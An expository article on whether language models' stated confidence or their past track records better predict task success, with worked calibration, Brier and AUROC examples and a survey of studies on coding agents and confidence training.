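# Verbalized confidence and track records as estimates of whether a language model will succeed

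## The two estimates and how their accuracy is scored

A language model that fixes one software bug may fail to fix the next, so people who give it a task usually want to know beforehand how likely it is to succeed. Two easy ways to estimate this are to ask the model and to calculate how often it has succeeded on similar tasks. The two estimates often disagree, and much recent research examines how reliable each one is.

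A programmer has a bug to fix and can use either a cheap model or a more reliable one that costs several times more. The programmer asks the cheap model for its chance of fixing the bug and gets 90%, but a log of earlier jobs shows that it fixed 60 of the last 100 bugs of this sort. The cheap model looks like the obvious choice if its chance is 90%, but if it is 60%, paying for the stronger model at once may be better, depending on the prices and the consequences of a failure. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) opens with a similar example. An engineer asks one AI agent whether a coding agent built on the same model can fix a login error, and gets an estimate of 72% before any code is written. A second agent reviews the finished patch and raises the estimate to 92%, but the patch fails.

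The 90% is an example of *verbalized confidence*, the probability of success that a model states, in words or numbers, when asked. It differs from *token probability*, the probability a model assigns internally to the words it outputs. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be accurate in one and inaccurate in the other, and that people and programs using a deployed model normally see only its text. The wording of the request also affects the probability the model states.

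The 60% comes from a *track record*, a model's recorded successes and failures on past tasks. People usually group these records by *category*, a set of tasks counted together, such as a subject, a difficulty level, or a cluster of similar prompts. The *base rate* is the share of all tasks in a set that the model gets right, regardless of category.

Either estimate can be used for *routing*, which means choosing which model, agent or procedure handles a task, or for *deferral*, which means passing a task from a cheaper model to a stronger one or to a person. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) uses "cascading" for setups where the cheaper model tries first and the system escalates only if the attempt looks poor. It also describes UniRoute, a router that relies entirely on track records. UniRoute sorts prompts into clusters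 by similarity, measures each model's error rate in each cluster, and sends a new prompt to the model with the lowest cost-adjusted error rate in that prompt's cluster.

If the cheap model fixes the bug, that one outcome cannot show whether 90% or 60% was the better estimate. Judging an estimate requires a batch of forecasts with known results, which can be checked for calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 70% of the tasks rated 70% should succeed. *Discrimination* is the ability of a score to rank successes above failures, even if the scores are too high or too low overall. Psychologists make the same distinction when they study how well people judge their own performance, and *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies their term for discrimination, "metacognitive sensitivity", to language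 models.

### Ten forecasts scored by hand

Suppose the cheap model tries to fix ten bugs, five small and five large, and states its confidence before each attempt. The numbers below are invented to keep the arithmetic short. The last column is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a fixed bug and 0 for a failure.

| Bug | Size | Verbalized confidence | Outcome | Squared error |
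|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small | 90% | fixed | 0.01 |
| 2 | small | 90% | fixed | 0.01 |
| 3 | small | 90% | fixed | 0.01 |
| 4 | large | 90% | fixed | 0.01 |
| 5 | large | 90% | failed | 0.81 |
| 6 | small | 80% | fixed | 0.04 |
| 7 | large | 80% | fixed | 0.04 |
| 8 | small | 80% | failed | 0.64 |
| 9 | large | 80% | failed | 0.64 |
| 10 | large | 60% | failed | 0.36 |

The model fixed six bugs out of ten but gave itself an 83% chance of success on average, so it overestimated itself by 23 percentage points. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) measure overconfidence the same way in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, subtracting the true success rate from the predicted one. They asked models for a probability of success before each of 1,140 Python tasks, and every model they tested was overconfident.

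An average can hide errors that cancel, so the usual measure of calibration looks at each level of confidence separately. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts the forecasts into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and observed accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

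Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b and N is the total. With bins ten points wide, the forecasts in the table fall into three bins. Five forecasts were 90%, and four of those bugs were fixed, for a gap of 0.10. Four were 80%, and two of those bugs were fixed, for a gap of 0.30. The one bug with a 60% forecast was not fixed, for a gap of 0.60. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.23. This equals the 23-point overconfidence only because confidence exceeds the success rate in all three bins.

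The *Brier score* is calculated without bins. It is the mean of the last column, 2.57 / 10 = 0.257, and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probability estimate.

*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. Each of the four successes at 90% ties with the failure at 90% and scores higher than the other three failures, which adds 3.5 points. Each of the two successes at 80% scores lower than the failure at 90%, ties with the two at 80% and scores higher than the one at 60%, which adds 2. The total is 4 × 3.5 + 2 × 2 = 18, and 18 / 24 = 0.75.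 AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that adding an equal amount to every stated probability does not change it.

### A perfectly calibrated forecast that cannot tell tasks apart

If we replace the model's stated confidence with the log's 60% for every bug, all ten forecasts land in one bin, where the stated probability and the observed rate are both 60%, so the ECE is zero. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) gives a short proof that this works for any model and any set of tasks, provided the constant equals the model's accuracy on that set. But all 24 pairs are now ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. A programmer who can afford to send three of the ten bugs to the expensive model can't use these forecasts to choose which three.

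*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), an early study of verbalized confidence, reported other measures alongside ECE because a system that guesses at random on two-choice questions and always states 50% confidence has a perfect ECE.

The Brier score produces a less expected result. The constant forecast scores 0.240 and the model's own statements score 0.257, so the forecast with no power to separate tasks wins. A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, recommend for this purpose, explains why:

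Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated and observed rates, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared distance of each bin's observed rate from the base rate, and it grows as the forecasts better separate easy tasks from hard ones. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 here), so no forecaster can change it. For the model's statements, the sum is 0.077 − 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.257. Their ranking of tasks lowers the sum by 0.060, but they are too high overall, which raises it by 0.077. For the constant forecast, the first two terms are zero, so the sum is 0.240.

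Subtracting 23 points from each of the model's stated confidence levels removes most of the penalty without changing their ranking. The programmer could not have known the right correction before seeing the results, but it shows how much the inflation obscured the value of that ranking. The table compares the adjusted estimates with the others and adds a track record that separates small bugs from large ones, assuming past success rates of 80% on small bugs and 40% on large ones.

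| Forecast for the ten bugs | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.23 | 0.257 | 0.75 |
| Verbalized confidence minus 23 points | 0.13 | 0.204 | 0.75 |
| 60% for every bug | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 80% for small bugs, 40% for large ones | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |

The adjusted statements have a lower Brier score than the flat 60% but a worse ECE. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) warns that the model with the lower squared error may still be less well calibrated. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, so it does not measure either one alone. To show what a confidence signal is good for, a study has to report them separately.

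The table also shows that calibration depends on the set of tasks as well as the forecast. The flat 60% is exactly right over all ten bugs, but 20 points too low for the small ones and 20 points too high for the large ones. If all of next month's bugs are large, a forecast that had an ECE of zero will be overconfident, even though the model hasn't changed. Matta and colleagues likewise complain that a good calibration score on a whole benchmark doesn't guarantee good calibration on the subject or difficulty level that a particular user cares about.

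The same problem appears in real data. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared confidence signals on 842 questions, of which a group of small open models answered 28% correctly. Verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.033, against 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. But agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Verbalized confidence had a low ECE because, after calibration, it stayed near the base rate, never rising above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set. It still carried some information, since a constant forecast of 28% would have had a Brier score of about 0.202.

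When discrimination is weak, even a well-calibrated model has to withhold many correct answers to avoid errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71, a little below the figure for verbalized confidence in the bug example. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct ones.

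### What bins and luck do to ECE

ECE remains the most common calibration measure, but besides not measuring discrimination, it is sensitive to single results and to bin width. Bug 10 is alone in its bin. If the model had happened to fix it, that bin would have gone from 60 points too confident to 40 points too cautious. The total ECE would then be 0.21 with bins ten points wide. For the same forecasts and outcomes, bins fifty points wide would give an ECE of 0.13, because all ten forecasts would share a bin and their errors would partly cancel.

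Language models make this worse because they report so few distinct confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three favorite values covered between 78% and 92% of its responses. Most bins are then empty or nearly empty, and moving a bin boundary slightly can shift many answers into a different bin. For one set of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, they obtained an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.102 with twenty, and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. Someone comparing models from different papers could easily mistake a difference in binning for a difference in calibration.

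Chance also raises ECE, because ECE averages absolute gaps, so random deviations above and below the true rate add up instead of canceling. A forecaster who states 60% for ten independent tasks, each with a true 60% chance of success, will have an ECE of about 0.12 on average. One remedy is to put the same number of forecasts in every bin, as *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) does, on the grounds that sparse bins make estimates erratic and comparisons between models misleading. Another is to report a margin of error. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* (2024) gives a method for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. Neither remedy makes a test on only ten tasks reliable.

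### A number for each task, or a number for each category

In the bug example, the model's stated confidence ranked the bugs better than either track record did, but it was too high on average, while both track records had the correct average. Studies of real systems also find overconfidence, often much larger. Kaddour and colleagues tested three models that were at the frontier in early 2026 on 100 hard programming tasks. Agents reviewing finished patches by GPT-5.2-Codex gave them an average 73% chance of working, but only 35% worked.

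Verbalized confidence also does not always vary between tasks, even though it can. In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chances before starting at 99% on average and succeeded on 22% of the tasks. *READY or Not* (2026), an evaluation of agents for business use, grouped results by which of four verdicts the agent had returned. Success fell from 86% for the easiest verdict to 34% for the hardest, while mean stated confidence fell only from 89% to 80%. Training a model to state better probabilities may not fix this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examined a model after such training and found that its success rate fell by 39.1% between an easier and a harder mathematics test, while its mean confidence fell by 9.7%.

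A track record kept by verdict or by test would have shown those drops, because it consists of outcomes. But track records are coarse. In *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026), a lead agent split questions into sub-tasks and assigned each one to a worker model. It completed fewer tasks when it chose workers by their past success counts, which amount to one overall rate per worker, than when it used an estimate that also depended on the sub-task. Finer categories narrow the gap, as the split into small and large bugs did, but each rate is then based on fewer past results.

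The cheap model's 90% might reflect something about this particular bug, or it might equally be the number the model gives for almost everything. The 60% comes from a hundred real attempts, but it would be the same for any other bug in the category.

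## How a model is asked for its confidence

The cheap model might have given a number other than 90% in reply to a different prompt. Anyone writing a prompt that asks for confidence has several choices to make, and the table shows sample wordings for the bug-fixing example.

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Form | "Give a probability from 0 to 100." | "Choose one: very low, low, medium, high, very high." |
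| Timing | "Before you start, how likely are you to fix this bug?" | "How likely is your finished patch to work?" |
| Subject | "Is this patch correct?" | "What share of bugs like this can you fix?" |
| Place | "Reply with a patch and your confidence in it." | A separate call that shows the patch and asks only for a confidence |
| Samples | Ask once | Ask ten times and average |
| Attitude | "Review this patch and estimate the chance that it works." | "Look for faults in this patch, then estimate the chance that it works." |

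### Numbers, phrases and the top of the scale

When a model states its confidence as a phrase, researchers have to convert the phrase to a number before they can score it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offered models seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and spaced them evenly between 0 and 1, so "high" counted as 0.83. If a model is right 95% of the time when it picks "high", this conversion makes it look underconfident. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tied each of ten phrases to a ten-point range of probability, so the conversion involves less guesswork.

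Asking for a number avoids the conversion, but models use few of the numbers available. Dai and Wang found that Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of exactly 100 on 68% of questions and got only 79% of those right. All seven models in this comparison discriminated slightly better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. On a measure where 1 is ideal, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini from 0.74 to 0.79. When the permitted range was 60 to 100, the models' answers clustered near the top instead of spreading out, and GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.69.

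Some replies are unusable. On an unusual scale from 3 to 38, 21% of the replies from Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, were well outside the range. Other models put the number in the middle of a long explanation or leave it out. Dropping these replies is risky because the remaining tasks may be easier than the dropped ones, so a study should report how many replies it dropped.

The rest of the wording also affects the scores. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two nearly identical requests for a score between 0 and 1 on 100 questions. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, the scores from the two requests correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, so both requests ranked the questions similarly, though one could still have produced higher scores overall. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven requests that differed in the scale, the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") or the set of phrases.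 Changing the request moved the scores more than changing other parts of the prompt did. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), cues about attitude consistently raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the models' internal probabilities. Telling the models to make their confidence reflect those probabilities made no significant difference.

### Before, during or after the attempt

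A programmer choosing between two models before paying for either needs an estimate made before the model attempts the task. This kind of estimate is based on the least information, since there is no patch to inspect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) prompted the model to state only how confident it was of answering a question correctly, without producing the answer.

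When asked for an advance estimate, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it replies, may attempt the task first. If the prompt asks for the chance of solving an equation, the model may solve the equation in its chain of thought and then state its confidence in the result. By then the programmer has already paid for the attempt. This is less of a problem for long coding jobs, because a model without tools can't run or test code while it reasons. For short questions, an experimenter has to read or restrict the chain of thought to know whether the estimate came before or after an attempt.

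An estimate made after the attempt can draw on the finished answer, but this doesn't always help. In Kaddour and colleagues' login example, reviewing the patch moved the estimate in the wrong direction.

A model can also flag uncertainty while it is working on an answer. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever a step looked unreliable. The training reward was 5 for a right answer without a marker, 3.5 for a right answer with one, 0 for a wrong answer with one, and −2 for a wrong answer without one. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. When the marker appears, a program can fetch a document while the answer can still change. But turning the marker into a probability requires a record of how often marked answers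 are wrong.

The request must also specify what the probability refers to. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defines two such probabilities. P(True) is the probability that a particular proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a given question correctly. If a model gets a question right on six tries out of ten, the ideal P(IK) is 60%, while the ideal P(True) is close to 100% for its right answers and close to 0% for its wrong ones. A question about general competence, such as what share of large bugs a model can fix, yields a success rate for the whole category, which can't be used to rank individual bugs by how likely the model is to fix them.

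### In the same reply or in a separate call

Asking for a confidence score along with the answer takes little extra computation and seems to have a negligible effect on accuracy. *Darmok* (2026), a paper on solving cryptic crosswords with language models, tested 463 clues with and without a confidence request. Removing the request changed accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points for both Gemini and Claude, well within chance. Removing the request for an explanation as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by 3.9 points, so asking for the explanation probably helped. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* also found no change in accuracy across eight tasks. It did find a slight shift in the internal probabilities of base models, which have not had the additional training that turns a model into an assistant.

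Asking a model for an answer and its confidence in the same reply may harm the confidence rating more than the answer. Miao and Ungar studied the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, the internal numbers that pass from one layer of the model to the next. They looked for two directions in these activations, one separating high from low stated confidence and one separating questions the model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. When the model only rated its confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, where 1 means identical and −1 means opposite. When it solved the problem and rated its confidence in one reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63.

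A separate call avoids this, but the model's stated confidence then depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models multiple-choice questions with an answer already filled in, either in the model's own turn or in the user's. On average, the models stated 18 points more confidence in the same answers when these were in their own turn. The gap was 27 points when the models had to choose a phrase instead of a percentage. The researchers propose presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it.

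That lowered calibration error considerably, but the design of the test may explain part of the gain. The models rated all four options of every question, and three of the four were wrong, so any method that lowers confidence overall reduces the error. On tasks that a model usually gets right, the same method could make it too cautious.

A model's replies are sampled at random, so its stated confidence can vary when the same request is repeated. A caller can repeat the request and average the numbers, or give the model more material to judge from. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model judged more accurately whether one of its answers was correct after seeing many other answers it had produced to the same question. Both methods require extra computation.

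Kaddour and colleagues tried two review prompts with coding agents. The neutral prompt doesn't specify what the reviewer should examine, while the fault-finding prompt makes the reviewer look for specific reasons to doubt the patch before giving a numerical confidence.

### Other ways to get a confidence score

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from several signals that don't rely on a stated number. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) compared these signals with verbalized confidence on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta.

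| Signal | How to obtain it | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Ask for a number from 0 to 10 | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Probability of "true" | Show the model its answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the word "true" | 0.369 | 0.592 |
| Token probability | Read the probabilities of the words in the answer itself | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among samples | Generate several answers and measure how often they match | 0.113 | 0.821 |
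| Probe | Train a small classifier to predict correctness from the model's activations | 0.019 | 0.817 |

Ranking answers by the stated number was little better than guessing, but the number is the easiest signal to get. Agreement works with any model that returns text, but it requires several attempts per question. Token probabilities and the probability of "true" require access that many commercial services don't give, and a probe requires access to the model's internals. The probe's very low ECE can't be fairly compared with that of the untrained signals, because the probe was trained on a track record of past answers marked right or wrong.

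Token probability can understate a model's confidence when a correct answer can be phrased in many ways, because the probability is divided among the phrasings. Asking the model whether a given answer is true avoids this problem. With reasoning models, token probability can instead be too high. The chain of thought usually determines the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer's words get a high probability whether or not the answer is correct.

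Verbalized confidence may also contain information that token probabilities lack. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o and three open models questions that they were allowed to decline. Verbalized confidence was worse than token probability at separating right from wrong answers, but it helped predict which questions the models would decline, even after accounting for token probability.

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions. They labeled each training question with GPT-3's track record on that type of problem, measured as the share of a sample of such questions it answered correctly. An easy question such as 10 × 10 could therefore get a low label, because GPT-3 failed at most two-digit multiplication. After training on addition and subtraction, the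 model's stated confidence had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.220 on questions with several right answers, compared with 0.341 for a constant confidence. On multiplication and division, it was no better than the constant, scoring 0.155 compared with 0.153.

In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues studied Anthropic's models, mostly by reading probabilities from inside the model instead of asking it for numbers. In 2023, *Just Ask for Calibration* reported that, for models trained on human feedback, the stated numbers were better calibrated than the token probabilities. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, a 2024 study by Xiong and others found that the stated numbers tended to be too high.

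Later work does not support the 2023 ranking as a general rule. Token probability beat verbalized confidence on both measures in the TriviaQA comparison. In the tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, all six chat models had a lower ECE for the probability of "true" than for a stated percentage. Researchers have also moved from improving prompts to training models directly on the accuracy of their stated confidence.

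### Training with a scoring rule

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a solid answer, and stated confidence has no effect on the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence:

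R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. If the answer's true chance of being correct is p, the confidence term has an average value of

−[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The second part does not depend on q, so the average penalty is lowest when the model states q = p. If the true chance is 60%, the average penalty is 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.24 for stating 60%.

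The correctness term means a model gains nothing by choosing answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence to avoid the penalty. When the stated confidence equals the probability p that the answer is right, the average total reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Rewarding Doubt (Bani-Harouni et al.) uses a logarithmic rule instead. For a stated confidence q, the reward is log q if the answer is correct and log(1 − q) if it is wrong, so the model also earns the most on average by reporting its true confidence. But this rule can't replace the squared error in the RLCR formula, because its penalties have no limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct, reported honestly, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Rewarding Doubt avoids this problem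 by having the model generate the answer first and rewarding only the confidence.

Both methods work well on the kind of question used in training. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Ordinary training gave an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, while RLCR gave 0.03 and 0.69, and the two accuracies were within a point of each other. Rewarding Doubt took the Llama model in the table from an ECE of 0.346 to 0.023 and from an AUROC of 0.586 to 0.859, with no loss of accuracy. Guo and colleagues also trained a model to state its confidence after reasoning, and reduced its ECE from 0.383 to 0.049. Their reward is 2q − q² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one, which is the RLCR formula multiplied out. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also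 having the model state its confidence in its reasoning.

The gains shrink on unfamiliar material. On six other sets of questions, the model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.21, much better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still a large error. Rewarding Doubt lowered its model's ECE from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical questions, but on common-sense questions the ECE rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293. The model's confidence did separate right from wrong common-sense answers better after training, with AUROC rising from 0.54 to 0.64.

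### Why stated confidence is too high

Several studies from 2026 examine models' internal activations to find where stated confidence comes from. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They changed its activations at the line break directly after an answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. This raised or lowered the confidence it then stated, so the model seems to form an assessment while answering and retrieve it later. Token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%.

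A probe of a model's activations can give a fairly good estimate of its success rate even when the model states a poor one. Besides the effect of joint prompts, Miao and Ungar found that the activations of Qwen2.5-7B contain a direction that tracks its actual success rate on a question, with a correlation of 0.80. The direction that tracks stated confidence is almost unrelated to the first direction, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

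Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced the inflation to particular components in two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and kept the cases where confidence then dropped sharply. They compared the two versions to find which parts of the network raised the stated confidence. Fewer than 0.6% of the connections accounted for 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers over low ones in these cases. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

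Adjusting ten of these components while the model stated its confidence reduced ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.063 for Llama. A stronger intervention, which replaced the components' output with an average, lowered Llama's ECE to 0.018 but gave a worse Brier score than the adjustment did (0.161 compared with 0.146). Llama's answers were the same under both interventions, so the stronger one probably moved the stated confidences toward the base rate of correct answers and made them less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. Both models are very small, though the adjustment also worked on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

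Training might improve a model's stated confidence if the model contains better information than it states. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, which before training gave near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions and set each question's target confidence, from 5% if no answers were correct to 95% if all were. Under the registered plan, the model was trained only on questions where its most common answer was correct. Almost all the targets were then high, so the model had no examples of low confidence to learn from, and its AUROC fell to 0.509.

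After that failure, Cacioli trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC on new questions to 0.774. A control with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and it was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%. Its accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. Cacioli presents the result as exploratory and in need of replication.

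Cacioli's training targets are based on how many samples are correct, so producing them requires an answer key. Cacioli calls this signal self-consistency, though the term normally means agreement among samples. Each target is the model's track record on one question, and the training taught the model to predict that record from the question and answer alone.

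## How closely verbalized confidence matches results

Coding tasks are a good check on stated confidence because automated tests determine whether a solution works. Two studies compared models' confidence with test results, one on short exercises and longer repairs, the other on difficult repairs only. In both, the models overestimated their chances, and their estimates only modestly helped predict which tasks they would fail.

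### Before the work starts

Barkan and colleagues tested models from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families on 1,140 Python tasks from BigCodeBench, a public benchmark. They showed the model a task, told it not to solve it, and asked for only a percentage giving the likelihood that it would solve the task correctly in a single attempt. They also warned that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake, hoping to encourage careful estimates without explicitly telling the model to avoid overconfidence. The models attempted the tasks in separate calls.

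Even with the warning, all the models were overconfident, but most models' confidence separated successes from failures better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at this. Only the Claude family showed a trend, with overconfidence falling at each step up in general capability and AUROC appearing to rise. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

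Reasoning models were tested with their reasoning switched off so that they could not solve a task before estimating their chances. The results may not apply to reasoning models as people normally use them. No people were tested on these tasks for comparison, but Barkan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cash and others in which models predicted their own performance on trivia and hand-drawn pictures about as well as people did, or better.

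### While the work is under way

Barkan and colleagues ran a second experiment on longer tasks, with reasoning switched on. They used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix an issue in an existing software repository. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a script. It estimated its chance of eventually succeeding after each call and again after submitting its work. The researchers told the agent in the prompt that they were evaluating the accuracy of these estimates, not its ability to fix the issue.

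For most of the ten models, the estimates did not improve as the agents learned more about each task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose during the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap in confidence between the two groups opened and then closed.

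Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after submitting than after their first tool call. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

Kaddour and colleagues used a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks require changing an average of 107 lines across about four files. A second agent built on the same model, as in the login example, estimated the coding agent's chance of success before, during and after the work. It could read the files but not run the tests. The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

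| When the second agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeeded) | Gemini 3 Pro (22% succeeded) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27% succeeded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
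| Finished patch, neutral prompt | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| Finished patch, fault-finding prompt | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Confidence fell during the work in Kaddour's study, whereas the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study grew more confident. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work to rate its own progress. In Kaddour's study, a separate observer read another agent's unfinished work and was prompted to look for signs of confusion and consider whether the approach was sound. The studies also used different models and benchmarks. The averaging may matter too, because Barkan and colleagues carried an agent's last estimate forward when it finished early. Their later averages therefore include completed work, while all of Kaddour's checkpoints come before the patch is complete. No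 experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

The observers' doubt grew on successful and failed tasks alike, so it would not have helped a program stop failing runs early. Average confidence for the two groups stayed within five points throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38 points). Its average then jumped from 17% at the three-quarter mark to 61% for the finished patch. The observers may have been reacting to the patch being incomplete, as every patch is at that stage.

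### Reviewing a finished patch

Seeing the finished patch did not seem to help the models in Kaddour's study predict success. All three had a slightly higher AUROC before the work than in a neutral review afterward, but none of the differences is statistically significant on its own. The figures are very uncertain because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. The 95% intervals for GPT-5.2-Codex are 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and those for Claude are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Most of the intervals include 0.5, the AUROC expected from chance.

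Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task involved a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and warned that the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the underlying browser software, would be hard to know. The reviewer judged the finished patch's logic sound and gave it an 82% chance of success, but it failed.

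The fault-finding prompt can reveal errors that a neutral review misses. For a one-line patch that failed on a task from the OpenLibrary project, the neutral review estimated an 85% chance of success. The fault-finding review found that another function would still leave the new field out of its output, and estimated 25%. Over all 100 tasks, fault-finding reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

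Lower ECE could mean only that the reviewer subtracted about the same amount from every estimate. This is what happened with GPT-5.2-Codex, where the prompt lowered estimates by 11 points for working patches and 12 points for failing ones. It lowered Claude's estimates by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. The prompt may have helped those two models tell working patches from failing ones, but with so few tasks, both differences could be due to chance.

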